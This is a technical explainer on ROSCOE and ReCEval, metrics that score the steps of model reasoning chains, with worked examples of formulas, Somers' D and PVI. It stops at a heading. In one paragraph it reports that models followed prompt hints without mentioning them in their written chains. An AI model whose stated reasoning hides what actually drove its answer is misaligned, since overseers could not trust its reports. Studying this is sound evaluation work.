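# ROSCOE and ReCEval: scoring the steps of a reasoning chain, and the training data this takes

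## Reasoning chains and how a metric for them is tested

A reasoning chain is the series of steps that a language model or a person writes on the way to an answer. Language models often solve problems better when a prompt asks for the steps first, and a reader can check the steps. Checking them by hand takes time, so researchers have built automatic metrics, programs that take a chain and return a score. Two early families of such metrics are ROSCOE (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues at Meta AI, 2022) and ReCEval (Prasad, Saha and colleagues at UNC Chapel Hill, 2023). Both teams wanted to score the steps themselves, at a time when most evaluations scored only the final answer.

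Prasad and colleagues begin with a school science question. A model is given four facts (the Moon is a moon, Earth is a planet, moons orbit planets, and gravity causes orbits) and has to explain what keeps the Moon in orbit around Earth. In its first step, it concludes that the Moon and Earth are both planets, because the Moon is a moon and Earth is a planet. In its second, it concludes that gravity makes the Moon orbit Earth, because gravity causes orbits. Its answer, Earth's gravity, is correct.

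The first step is wrong, and it would not help answer the question even if it were right. It should have concluded from the facts that the Moon orbits Earth. The second step assumes this, although no earlier step established it. The final answer is still correct because no later step happens to use the mistake, so the chain gets full credit under answer accuracy, the share of problems answered correctly.

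Chains like this are common. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of the field, Lee and Hockenmaier cite results from ProcessBench, a benchmark of step errors in mathematics, where invalid chains with correct answers reach 51.8 percent on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over a given text, 49.5 percent of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still end in the correct answer. In some of these chains, the model falls back on memorised knowledge that happens to agree with the correct answer, while in others a later step corrects the conclusion but not the earlier error. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that between 50 and 69 percent of the correct answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters came with flawed reasoning. The paper counts reasoning as flawed if it scores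 below 0.8 on the paper's own scale, so the range depends on that threshold, and larger models may do better.

ROSCOE and ReCEval score only the written text, so they can't show whether it reflects the process inside the model that produced the answer. Prasad and colleagues left this as an open question. Later evidence gives reason to doubt that the text reflects this process. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models followed a hint in the prompt but never mentioned it in their chains. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that some authors use "faithful" to mean agreement with the problem statement and the earlier steps, while others use it to mean agreement with the model's internal process. ROSCOE's "faithfulness" scores, like the GRACE figure above, concern the first kind of agreement.

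### The parts of a chain, and two ways of comparing sentences

The source is the problem statement and its question. In the Moon example, it is the four facts and the question about the orbit. A step is one unit of the chain, usually one sentence, though where to divide a chain is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier note that the layout of a chain depends on the model's tuning data, so treating each sentence as a step can produce steps of very different sizes from different models. Prasad and colleagues also tried treating each claim as a step and treating the whole chain as one step. With either choice, their scores tracked several kinds of error less well than with sentences.

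A gold chain is a reference solution that comes with a dataset, usually written by humans. Golovneva and colleagues call the model's chain the "hypothesis" and the gold chain the "reference", hence the term "reference-free".

To compare two pieces of text, ROSCOE mostly uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector (a long list of numbers). Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v, u·v / (|u||v|), measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

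A high similarity does not make a step correct. Prasad and colleagues took a sound version of the Moon chain and reversed one conclusion, so that the Moon does *not* orbit Earth. ROSCOE's similarity score fell only from 0.86 to 0.67, presumably because most of the wording stayed the same. ReCEval's score for correctness within a step fell from 0.91 to 0.25. (ReCEval's own authors chose the example, to show the difference.)

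A natural language inference (NLI) model deals more directly with the logical relation between two texts. It gives the probabilities that the first text entails the second, that it contradicts the second, and that it does neither. A good NLI model should give a low probability of entailment to the step from "the Moon is a moon and Earth is a planet" to "both are planets". ROSCOE and ReCEval both use an NLI model from Laurer and colleagues (2022). ROSCOE uses only its probability of contradiction, while ReCEval also uses its probability of entailment.

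### Three uses of human data

People's work enters these metrics at three points, and it is easy to run them together.

Some of ROSCOE's scores require a gold chain for every problem at the time of scoring. They compare the new chain with the gold chain, for instance to find a step missing from the new one. Gold chains are slow and expensive to write, and Prasad and colleagues add that a problem may have more than one right solution. A sound chain can then score poorly because it takes a different route from the gold chain.

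Gold chains can also serve as training data. Golovneva and colleagues took an existing encoder and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on gold chains for ROSCOE. Prasad and colleagues did the same with the language model used for some of ReCEval's scores. After this training, scoring a chain for a new problem requires only the chain and its source.

To produce step labels, an annotator reads a model's chain and marks whether a particular step contains an error, rather than writing a solution. Golovneva and colleagues had five experts do this for 965 chains from five datasets. The experts answered nine yes/no questions about errors, from faulty grammar to wrong arithmetic, and gave each chain two overall ratings from 1 to 5. They needed about two and a half minutes per chain. Accurate labels had been hard to get from anonymous crowd workers, even at more than $30 an hour. Both teams used the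 experts' labels to test their metrics, not to train them.

Golovneva and colleagues call a metric "reference-free" or "unsupervised" when its only inputs are the source and the chain. Such a metric uses no gold chains during scoring, but it can still rely on a model trained on thousands of them. "Unsupervised" is a confusing term here because elsewhere in machine learning it usually describes how a model was trained, not the inputs to a metric. A common criticism of both families is that they need fine-tuning on annotated chains. Being reference-free does not answer this criticism, which is about training.

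### Somers' D and AUC

Testing a metric, which the literature calls meta-evaluation, requires chains whose faults are already known. Some come from data with step labels. Others are made by taking gold chains and damaging half of them by rule. Golovneva and colleagues wrote twelve such rules, including ones that repeat, delete, swap or negate a step, insert a step from another problem, or change a number in a calculation. The resulting perturbed chains need no hand labeling, because the rule determines the fault. In both cases, each chain is labeled sound or flawed, and the test measures how well the metric's scores agree with those labels.

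Both teams use Somers' D, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Call the label X, with 1 for a sound chain and 0 for a flawed one, and call the score Y. Then

D = τ(X,Y) / τ(X,X)

where τ is Kendall's tau, in the simple version that SciPy, the software library both teams used, names tau-a. To compute it, go through all possible pairs of chains. τ(X,Y) is the share of pairs that label and score put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A tie in either one adds nothing. τ(X,X) is then just the share of pairs whose labels differ.

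Suppose three sound chains score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two flawed chains score 0.6 and 0.5. Five chains make ten pairs. In four of those pairs both chains have the same label, so they drop out, which leaves six. The sound chain scores higher in four of the six and lower in one (0.5 against 0.6), and the scores tie in one. So τ(X,Y) = (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3 and τ(X,X) = 6/10 = 0.6, which gives D = 0.5.

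Without the division, a perfect metric, which scores every sound chain above every flawed one, would reach only 0.6 on these five chains, because the four pairs with equal labels cannot raise τ(X,Y). Golovneva and colleagues prefer D to Kendall's tau for this reason, since D can reach 1 whatever the mix of sound and flawed chains.

Other studies report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For present purposes it is the probability that a randomly chosen sound chain scores higher than a randomly chosen flawed one, with a tie counting as half. In the example it is (4 + ½)/6 = 0.75. Newson, in *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics* (2002), sets out how the two are related. Let *w* be the probability that the sound chain scores higher, *l* the probability that it scores lower, and *t* the probability of a tie. Then D = *w* − *l* and AUC = *w* + *t*/2. Since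 *w* + *l* + *t* = 1,

2 × AUC − 1 = 2*w* + *t* − (*w* + *l* + *t*) = *w* − *l* = D.

A D of 0.5 is therefore an AUC of 0.75, and a metric that does no better than chance has a D of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. ReCEval's best result for overall quality on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is a D of 0.36, or an AUC of 0.68. The same conversion applies even though quality is rated from 1 to 5 instead of labeled yes or no, so when two chains have different ratings, the better one gets the higher score about two times in three.

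Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. If the scores of the five chains above all fell between 0.50 and 0.51, in the same order, D would still be 0.5. So even when D is high, a user cannot use it to choose the score below which to distrust a chain.

A metric can also get a D close to 1 without being good at detecting errors. In one version of the perturbation test, Golovneva and colleagues gave the metrics the gold chain as a reference, and even ROUGE, a family of scores that count overlapping words, reached 1.000 on all six datasets. The undamaged chains in that test were the gold chains themselves, so only they matched the reference perfectly. D can also mislead when an error is rare. Only two of the 200 GSM8K chains that the experts annotated contained a repetition. Prasad and colleagues report a D of 0.98 on this error for ROSCOE's logical scores, which measure contradiction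 and have no obvious reason to catch repetition, and they warn that such an unbalanced sample produces spurious correlations.

The published figures are maxima as well, because each family contains several scores and the tables report the best one. The main tables in *ROSCOE* also take the highest value over all the kinds of error in a dataset. Prasad and colleagues report each kind of error separately, and their appendix shows how much the choice of score matters. On perturbed chains from EntailmentBank, the dataset behind the Moon example, one of ReCEval's correctness scores gets 0.89 for hallucinated content but only 0.14 for negated conclusions, where a different correctness score gets 0.88. Someone with new chains to evaluate has to pick a score before knowing which errors they contain.

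## How ROSCOE scores a chain

ROSCOE is a set of 18 scores in four groups. No formula combines them into an overall score, so users choose which ones to use. Golovneva and colleagues designed the scores around nine types of error that language models make. To identify these types, they prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to explain its answers to questions on logic and everyday knowledge. They then read these explanations, along with chains published by another team, and sorted the mistakes.

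The examples below are adapted from the ROSCOE paper. The last column adds up the experts' labels for the 965 model-written chains, and one chain can count under several types.

| Error | Meaning | Example | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The chain lacks something it needs to reach the right answer | The question is about pairs of legs, and the chain counts legs but never halves the total | 396 |
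| Factuality | A detail does not match the source | Anakin caught 10 fish in the source, Locsin in the chain | 165 |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or do not hang together | All the graphite is inside the reactor, then some is outside | 159 |
| Redundancy | A step is true but unnecessary | The source states that Bob is cold, and the chain cites a rule about blue things to show it | 86 |
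| Commonsense | The chain gets general knowledge wrong | A wife changes half of ten diapers, and the chain adds her five to her husband's share | 85 |
| Grammar | The wording is faulty or unnatural | "He eats 4 pieces of gum a day and lasts 30 days" | 31 |
| Hallucination | A step brings in something irrelevant or wrong that the source does not contain | Two players order vegetarian meals "for a total of 2 ounces of meat" | 27 |
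| Repetition | A step paraphrases an earlier one | The chain works out 120 pieces of gum a month, then states it twice more | 10 |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong | 20 × 20 = 40 | 10 |

The scores are not well matched to how often these errors occur. Missing steps occur in 41 percent of the chains, but the only score aimed directly at them requires a gold chain. Repetition occurs in about 1 percent but has two scores of its own. No score checks arithmetic. The coherency count also covers more than its name suggests, because the experts' question included conclusions without enough support as well as contradictions.

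### Alignment with the source

The largest group, semantic alignment (SA), has ten scores, all built from one quantity. Take a chain with steps h₁ to h_N and a source with sentences s₁ to s_T. For each step, use the sentence encoder to find the source sentence with the highest cosine. The step's alignment value is then

αᵢ = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2.

Adding 1 to the cosine and halving the result rescales it to a range of 0 to 1. A step scores 1 if its vector points the same way as that of some source sentence, and 0.5 if it is at right angles to its best match. It scores below 0.5 only if its cosine with every source sentence is negative. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, Golovneva and colleagues report average alignments from 0.5 to 1.0, so a score of 0.6 is near the bottom of that range.

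Suppose a source reads "Ana baked 12 rolls in the morning and 8 in the afternoon. How many rolls did she bake?" A model answers in two steps, and the second is wrong. The cosines here are invented for illustration.

| | "Ana baked 12 rolls in the morning and 8 in the afternoon." | "How many rolls did she bake?" |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "Ana baked 12 rolls and then 8 more." | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Step 2: "12 + 8 = 21." | 0.4 | 0.2 |

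The best cosines are 0.8 for step 1 and 0.4 for step 2, so the alignment values are (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. Faithfulness-Step is their mean:

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σᵢ αᵢ = (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8.

Info-Step, short for informativeness, also matches each source sentence to the step most like it, to measure how much of the source the chain uses. The first source sentence has a best cosine of 0.8 and the question has 0.5, which give alignment values of 0.9 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.825. Info-Step is the average of this mean and the 0.8 from matching steps to the source, (0.825 + 0.8)/2, or about 0.81.

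Faithfulness-Token works like Faithfulness-Step but also scores tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. It aligns each token in the chain with the most similar token in the source, then averages the alignment values of all steps and tokens. Because tokens far outnumber steps, the score depends mostly on individual tokens. In a chain of two steps with ten tokens each, the steps supply only 2 of the 22 values.

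Repetition-Token compares each step with the steps before it. For each pair of steps, it finds the best alignment of each token in the later step with a token in the earlier one, and averages these values. The score is 1 minus the highest average of any pair. If the highest average is 0.8, between "12 + 8 = 21" and step 1, the score is 0.2. Higher is better for all ROSCOE scores, so a high repetition score means little repetition, and a high hallucination score means few signs of hallucination.

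### Adding a gold chain

The other six SA scores use the same alignment value but also require a gold chain, with steps r₁ to r_K. The simplest is Reasoning Alignment, the mean alignment of the chain's steps with the gold steps. Redundancy is the minimum of the same values, so a single step unlike anything in the gold chain sets the score. Missing Step reverses the direction:

Missing Step = minᵢ align(rᵢ → h).

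For each gold step, ROSCOE's missing-step metric finds the most similar step in the new chain and measures how well the two align. The score is the lowest of these alignment values. If three gold steps have alignments of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.6, and the chain probably left out the third gold step.

Hallucination combines two comparisons. For each step, take its shortfall from a perfect alignment with the source and multiply it by its shortfall from a perfect alignment with the gold chain. The score is

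Hallucination = 1 − maxᵢ [(1 − align(hᵢ → s)) × (1 − align(hᵢ → r))].

A step with an alignment of 0.6 to the source and 0.5 to the gold chain has shortfalls of 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is a penalty of 0.2, so the score is 0.8. If the gold chain contains the same step, its shortfall is 0 and there is no penalty. Golovneva and colleagues included the gold-chain factor so that useful general knowledge, which often doesn't appear in the source, would not count as hallucination. Multiplying the shortfalls also compresses the scale. If each step has a non-negative cosine with at least one sentence in the source and one in the gold chain, neither shortfall can exceed 0.5, so the score can't fall below 0.75.

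The Commonsense score applies the same product to the gold steps. It detects a gold step that is far from both the source and the new chain, such as "1 foot is 12 inches" in a problem that never mentions the conversion. The last of the six, Semantic Coverage-Step, compares how close the gold chain and the new chain each are to the source, though two chains with quite different content can be equally close.

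### Similarity, contradiction and fluency

The semantic similarity (SS) group uses the same encoder on larger units. Meta published the encoder on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and its model card there, Hugging Face's *roscoe-512-roberta-base*, describes both uses: the model embeds each step separately and also the chain as a whole. Info-Chain is [1 + cos(h, s)]/2, where h is now the vector of the entire chain and s that of the entire source. Semantic Coverage-Chain is the same formula with the gold chain in place of the source. The third score in the group compares pairs of steps:

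Repetition-Step = [1 − max cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] / 2, over all pairs with j < i.

Ana's chain has only one pair of steps. If its cosine is 0.3, the score is (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35. An exact repetition has a cosine of 1 and gets 0. Two unrelated steps, with a cosine of 0, get only 0.5, although Golovneva and colleagues describe 1 as the perfect value for every score. A score of 1 would require every pair of steps to point in opposite directions, which is impossible with more than two steps.

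The logical inference (LI) group replaces the encoder with the NLI model and uses its probability of contradiction, p. There are two scores:

Self-Consistency = 1 − max p(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs of steps with j < i

Source-Consistency = 1 − max p(hᵢ, sⱼ), over all steps and all source sentences.

If the NLI model gives a 0.1 probability that Ana's two steps contradict each other, Self-Consistency is 0.9. In a longer chain, the score is one minus the highest contradiction probability among all pairs of steps. Golovneva and colleagues reason that a contradiction anywhere in the chain signals a failure of the whole argument. The same reasoning would also apply to a step with no basis in the source, but Faithfulness-Step averages over the steps, so well-grounded steps can offset an ungrounded one.

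The language coherence (LC) group has two scores for how predictable the wording is and one for grammar. The first two use GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, to calculate perplexity. This is the inverse of the probability that the model gives to each token, averaged geometrically. For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is √(1/16) = 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. Since lower perplexity means more predictable text, ROSCOE inverts it:

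Perplexity-Chain = 1 / PPL(h)

Perplexity-Step = 1 / [(1/N) Σᵢ PPL(hᵢ)].

Perplexity-Chain uses GPT-2 to predict each token from all the earlier tokens in the chain, while Perplexity-Step uses only the earlier tokens in the same step. Perplexity-Step averages the steps' perplexities and then takes the inverse, so one step with a high perplexity can dominate the score. For example, steps with perplexities of 10 and 90 average 50 and score 0.02, whereas two steps with perplexities of 10 would score 0.1.

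Grammar is the probability a classifier assigns to a step being acceptable English, averaged over all steps. The Hugging Face user cointegrated describes the classifier, *roberta-large-cola-krishna2020*, as a RoBERTa-large model trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled for grammatical acceptability.

The table lists all 18 scores. "Encoder" means a version of SimCSE, an existing sentence encoder. It is the only one of the four models that Golovneva and colleagues trained further for ROSCOE.

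| Group | Score | Gold chain? | Model | How it combines values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | Faithfulness-Step | No | Encoder | Mean over steps |
| SA | Faithfulness-Token | No | Encoder | Mean over steps and tokens |
| SA | Info-Step | No | Encoder | Average of a mean over steps and a mean over source sentences |
| SA | Repetition-Token | No | Encoder | 1 − maximum over pairs of steps |
| SA | Hallucination | Yes | Encoder | 1 − maximum over steps |
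| SA | Redundancy | Yes | Encoder | Minimum over steps |
| SA | Semantic Coverage-Step | Yes | Encoder | Difference between two averages |
| SA | Reasoning Alignment | Yes | Encoder | Mean over steps |
| SA | Commonsense | Yes | Encoder | 1 − maximum over gold steps |
| SA | Missing Step | Yes | Encoder | Minimum over gold steps |
| SS | Info-Chain | No | Encoder | None, uses the whole chain |
| SS | Repetition-Step | No | Encoder | Maximum over pairs of steps, reversed and halved |
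| SS | Semantic Coverage-Chain | Yes | Encoder | None, uses the whole chain |
| LI | Self-Consistency | No | NLI model | 1 − maximum over pairs of steps |
| LI | Source-Consistency | No | NLI model | 1 − maximum over pairs of a step and a source sentence |
| LC | Perplexity-Chain | No | GPT-2 Large | None, uses the whole chain |
| LC | Perplexity-Step | No | GPT-2 Large | Mean over steps, then inverted |
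| LC | Grammar | No | CoLA classifier | Mean over steps |

### One number per chain

Each of these formulas returns a single number for the whole chain, although ROSCOE is known for scoring steps. Most first calculate a value for each step or pair of steps, then take the mean or maximum. A user who wants to find the faulty step has to save the individual values.

Even then, the result can be ambiguous. The step with the lowest alignment value is the one least like the source, but that may be because it draws a new conclusion. When two steps contradict each other, Self-Consistency can identify the pair but not which step is wrong. Info-Chain and Perplexity-Chain have no step values to save, so one would have to delete the steps one at a time and rescore the chain after each deletion.

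Averaging also hides single errors. If the best cosine of one step falls by *d* in a chain of *N* steps, Faithfulness-Step falls by only *d*/(2*N*). In a chain of 20 steps, a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the score by 0.01. Golovneva and colleagues found that scores from the encoder varied by about that much from run to run until they fixed the random seed.

Later users have mostly reported chain-level scores. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 reference-free scores, which are the 11 in the table plus versions of Perplexity-Step and Grammar that take the worst step instead of the mean. These two versions are more sensitive to a single bad step, but they don't show which step it is. *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) reduces ROSCOE further, to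 one number for each group and a mean of the four. This mean is hard to interpret because the groups use different scales. For example, a perplexity of 20 becomes a score of 0.05, while the lowest Faithfulness-Step score is about 0.5.

### Where similarity goes wrong

Some scoring mistakes come from the formulas, whatever the quality of the encoder. A chain that copies sentences from the source gets a Faithfulness-Step of exactly 1, because every step has a perfect match. Golovneva and colleagues give an example from DROP, a set of questions about text passages. The model was asked which of several events in a Russian campaign against the Ottomans came first, and it copied most of the passage. The experts marked the chain as redundant, but its Info-Step was 0.966.

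A useful reasoning step, on the other hand, often states something that the source doesn't, and the further it goes beyond the source, the lower its alignment value tends to be. One ProofWriter chain reads "Gary is red. All red things are nice. Gary is nice." The first two sentences come from the source and the third is a correct deduction from them. Its Faithfulness-Step was 0.740, the lowest of any undamaged chain in that test, and Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to the last sentence. A true fact from outside the source, such as the number of inches in a foot, has the same problem. The Hallucination score can account for such a fact, but only when a gold chain contains it.

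Wording also affects the scores. In one story from SemEval, a set of commonsense questions, the narrator wraps a tie for Father's Day. The model correctly rejects the claim that the present was for Christmas, "because it was Father's Day," and this chain got a Faithfulness-Step score of 0.635. A chain about another SemEval story, in which someone cooks an omelet, mentions a nurse who isn't in the story. It scored 0.776. That was in the lowest quarter for the dataset, so the score did partly reflect the hallucination, but the correct chain scored even lower. Li and colleagues likewise found ROSCOE's scores noisy and highly sensitive to style.

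Wrong sums are even harder to detect. Changing "12 + 8 = 21" to "12 + 8 = 20" replaces one number, and the two versions may be almost equally close to the source. In a GSM8K problem, Rory orders two subs, two bags of chips and two cookies, with a 20 percent delivery fee and a $5 tip. The chain counts only one of each item and gets $17 instead of $29. Its prices and items all come from the source, and it scored 0.801 for faithfulness, near the top of the dataset's range of 0.60 to 0.81.

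When chains contain only equations, ROSCOE can score an incorrect chain above a correct one. In ASDIV, a set of short word problems, the correct answer "10-(3+2)=5" got an Info-Step score of 0.561, while a chain with shuffled operations that included "3+1=3" and "1/3=4" got 0.705. The comparison is rough because the problems were different, but a threshold set between the two scores would accept the incorrect chain and reject the correct one.

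Info-Chain depends heavily on overlapping words, as two examples of negation show. Golovneva and colleagues negated the first step of an EntailmentBank chain about the phases of the moon, which had stated that a new phase occurs about once a week. The step was otherwise a copy of a source sentence, and the chain's Info-Chain score was only 0.542. In another chain, they negated the conclusion that an animal hunted down to a population of zero would go extinct, and the score was 0.983. The conclusion shared little wording with the source, so negating it barely changed the similarity, even though this error is more serious for the argument.

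The repetition scores have the opposite weakness, since they can penalize a correct chain whose steps resemble each other. One correct GSM8K chain multiplies 2 by 40, adds 18, works out how many plants Mary gives away, and subtracts them. Every step is a short sentence about numbers of potted plants, and the chain's Repetition-Step score was 0.001, as low as for chains that really repeat themselves.

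### Missing and misplaced steps

Without a gold chain, ROSCOE has no reference that shows which steps are missing, and deleting a step can even improve a score. If Ana's chain stops after step 1, it never answers the question, but Faithfulness-Step rises from 0.8 to 0.9 because the lower of the two alignment values is gone. Info-Step also rises, from about 0.81 to 0.86, because step 1 was already the best match for both source sentences. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that their reference-free scores do not consistently identify missing steps.

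The order of the steps has even less effect. The encoder embeds each step on its own, so shuffling the chain doesn't change Faithfulness-Step, Info-Step or Repetition-Step. Shuffling doesn't change Source-Consistency, Perplexity-Step or Grammar either, so at least six of the 11 reference-free scores ignore order, even though a proof shouldn't use a result before deriving it. Lee and Hockenmaier treat this as a separate criterion, coherence, which requires earlier steps to supply what a step relies on. A sentence like "Next, we add 42 to 16" fails if nothing before it has explained the 42. Info-Chain and Perplexity-Chain process the whole text in order, so shuffling can change them, but neither checks where the 42 came from.

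Info-Chain also has a length limit. Golovneva and colleagues set the encoder's maximum at 512 tokens, and many current models write chains of thousands.

### Where contradiction and fluency fall short

The two LI scores are a weak test of logic. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish between a step that follows from earlier ones and a step that merely does not contradict them, and they count ROSCOE among the metrics that check only the second. If Ana's chain added "She baked them for her sister," an ideal NLI model would label this neutral, not a contradiction, and both scores would stay high. An unsupported conclusion can score high for the same reason.

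Comparing two sentences at a time also misses contradictions that depend on three or more. Suppose a source states that an intact reactor is safe and that no graphite lies outside a safe reactor. A chain then claims that the reactor is intact and that there is graphite outside it. The two rules together imply that these claims can't both be true. But no two of these sentences contradict each other, so even a perfect NLI model would give the chain full marks on both LI scores.

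Long chains carry the opposite risk of false alarms, because they have more pairs of steps to compare. A two-step chain has one pair, a 10-step chain has 45 and a 20-step chain has 190. If the NLI model wrongly reported a contradiction in 1 percent of pairs, and these mistakes were independent, it would flag 1 percent of sound two-step chains, 36 percent of sound 10-step chains and 85 percent of sound 20-step chains. Real mistakes are not independent, so the figures will differ, but a low Self-Consistency score is weaker evidence of a real contradiction in a long chain than in a short one.

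The NLI model makes ordinary mistakes as well. In one example from ESNLI, a set of sentence pairs with explanations, the source describes people standing in a line for beer and curry. The chain's conclusion is that they are not standing in line, because they are "not just standing in line." Source-Consistency was 0.976 despite the contradiction. In another chain, two embracing women must be friends or family, and they are not fighting. The experts marked a logical error, and Self-Consistency was only 0.079. Golovneva and colleagues count this as a partial success, since contradictions and faulty deductions often go together. But no two sentences in the chain plainly contradict each other, so the score may have been low for the wrong reason.

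Both scores also depend on the same NLI model, although one compares a step with the source and the other compares it with earlier reasoning. A model that is good at one comparison may not be good at the other, and Lee and Hockenmaier warn that using one evaluator for criteria that don't transfer leads to worse results.

The LC scores don't use the source. GPT-2 gets only the chain, so it can't detect the error if Anakin caught the fish and the chain credits Locsin. A fluent false statement can score better than a correct but unusual calculation. Perplexity-Chain may even reward repetition, since a sentence is easier for a language model to predict right after it has appeared.

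Grammar does somewhat better at its narrower task. It gave 0.053 to "One raise to any power be one, so our answer be 1," whose mathematics is correct. But it gave 0.982 to a sentence about dice from which Golovneva and colleagues had removed the verb "find." The classifier also penalizes sentences that sound odd, so it sometimes gives factual errors low scores. A chain with the claim that "most pupal steps go through larval stages after hatching" got 0.258, the lowest score in that chain's test set.

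Nandi and colleagues argue that ROSCOE's scores are closely tied to the mechanical perturbations they were designed to detect. The formulas make this plausible for some errors. An inserted copy of a step brings Repetition-Step to 0, and a random sentence from another problem is usually far from the source. But a model's own mistakes are often more like the one in Rory's order, where the total is wrong even though the words are right.

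## How ReCEval scores a chain

Prasad and colleagues treat a reasoning chain as an informal proof of its answer. Each step of a good proof must be correct, meaning its conclusion follows from the information in the step itself, the earlier steps and the source. It must also be informative, meaning it adds something new that helps to reach the answer. ReCEval has two alternative scores for correctness within a step, one for consistency between steps, and one for informativeness. All four are reference-free, and none uses cosine similarity, which most of ROSCOE depends on.

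### Dividing a step into claims

ReCEval first splits the chain into sentences, which serve as its steps, and then splits each step into reasoning content units, or RCUs. An RCU is a single claim. To find the claims, ReCEval uses a semantic role labeller, a model that picks out each verb in a sentence and the phrases that belong to it, such as who acts and on what. A repaired first step for the Moon chain might read:

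"The Moon is a moon, Earth is a planet and moons orbit planets, so the Moon orbits Earth."

The sentence has four verbs and makes four claims. Simple rules then sort the claims into premises and a conclusion, based on their position and certain linking words. Here the claim after "so" is the conclusion. If the sentence began "The Moon orbits Earth because", the conclusion would come first.

The rest of the method depends on this sorting. If the rules mislabelled "moons orbit planets" as the conclusion, ReCEval would test whether that general fact follows from a fact about one moon, and a sound step would fail the test. The labeller also looks for verbs, so it works better on prose than on bare equations such as "12 + 8 = 20".

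### Correctness within a step

The simpler of the two scores for correctness within a step comes straight from the NLI model. ReCEval joins the premises into one text and takes the probability that they entail the conclusion:

Intra-step correctness (entailment) = P_entail(premises, conclusion).

Both steps of the faulty Moon chain should score poorly. The second fails because its only premise is that gravity causes orbits, and it also needs the premise that the Moon orbits Earth.

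This test is stricter than ROSCOE's, which an unsupported claim can pass if it contradicts nothing. Lee and Hockenmaier list ReCEval alongside ROSCOE among the metrics that check only for contradictions. That is true of ReCEval's score for consistency between steps, but not of the score described here.

However, people rarely write out every premise, so a step that relies on common knowledge can fail a strict entailment test. Prasad and colleagues therefore offer an alternative score that uses a quantity called V-information to measure how much the premises help a language model predict the conclusion.

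### V-information and PVI

In Shannon's information theory, the mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The definition assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use coded messages intercepted from an opponent to illustrate the problem with this assumption. The messages contain a great deal of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but someone who cannot break the code learns almost nothing.

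Deduction raises the same difficulty. A valid deduction adds no Shannon information, because the premises already fix the conclusion. If a source states that Ana baked 12 rolls and then 8 more, the step "12 + 8 = 20" adds none. But the step can still make the answer much easier to predict for a model that is poor at sums, and ReCEval has to measure this kind of help.

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with a limited set of prediction models, which they call V. Write f[x](y) for the probability that a model f gives to y when its input is x, and ∅ for an empty input. The quantity −ln f[x](y) measures how surprising y is to the model. It is 0 when the model is certain of y, and it grows as the probability falls. Then

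H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −ln f[X](Y) that any model in V can reach

H_V(Y) = the same with ∅ in place of X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The last line is the V-information from X to Y. If the best model's average surprise is 1.2 without X and 0.4 with it, the V-information is 0.8. It can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require V to include models that ignore their input. If V includes every possible function, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

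V-information is an average over many examples, while a metric for steps needs a value for each one. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, supply this with pointwise V-information, or PVI:

PVI(x → y) = ln g′[x](y) − ln g[∅](y).

Here g′ is a model trained to predict y from x, and g is trained to predict y from an empty input. The average PVI over a dataset is the V-information. A single PVI is negative when x makes y less probable. Ethayarajh and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits. The natural logarithms used here give it in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same factor, so it does not affect Somers' D.

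Ethayarajh and colleagues designed PVI to measure how difficult each example in a dataset is for a model, and they also used it to find labelling mistakes. In CoLA, the grammar dataset behind one of ROSCOE's classifiers, "Cynthia chewed." was labelled "unacceptable" and had a PVI of −3.5 bits. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences had the wrong label, but "Wash you!", which is unacceptable English, scored lower still, at −4.6 bits. A low PVI can therefore indicate either an error or just an example that is hard for the model.

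PVI also depends on the data and the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!", labelled "positive", could come from a set of restaurant reviews or film reviews and should have a different PVI in each. When they compared different models on the same examples, the PVIs correlated above 0.80 on one language inference dataset but only between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA. So a PVI threshold for reasoning steps that works with one model may not work with another.

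### PVI as a score for correctness

ReCEval applies the formula with the premises as x and the conclusion as y:

Intra-step correctness (PVI) = ln g′[premises](conclusion) − ln g[∅](conclusion).

Suppose a language model gives "the Moon orbits Earth" a probability of 0.001 without the premises and 0.1 with them. The score is ln 100, or 4.6. If the premises instead lower the probability of "both are planets" from 0.001 to 0.0005, the score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. (The probabilities in this section's worked examples are invented.) Both models first need training on gold chains.

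Unlike the entailment score, this score has no fixed range. Since no probability exceeds 1, its maximum is −ln g[∅](conclusion), which is 6.9 for a conclusion with a probability of 0.001 without any premises and 2.3 for one with a probability of 0.1. A perfect inference to a conclusion that was already likely can therefore score below a mediocre inference to an unlikely one.

### Consistency with the source and earlier steps

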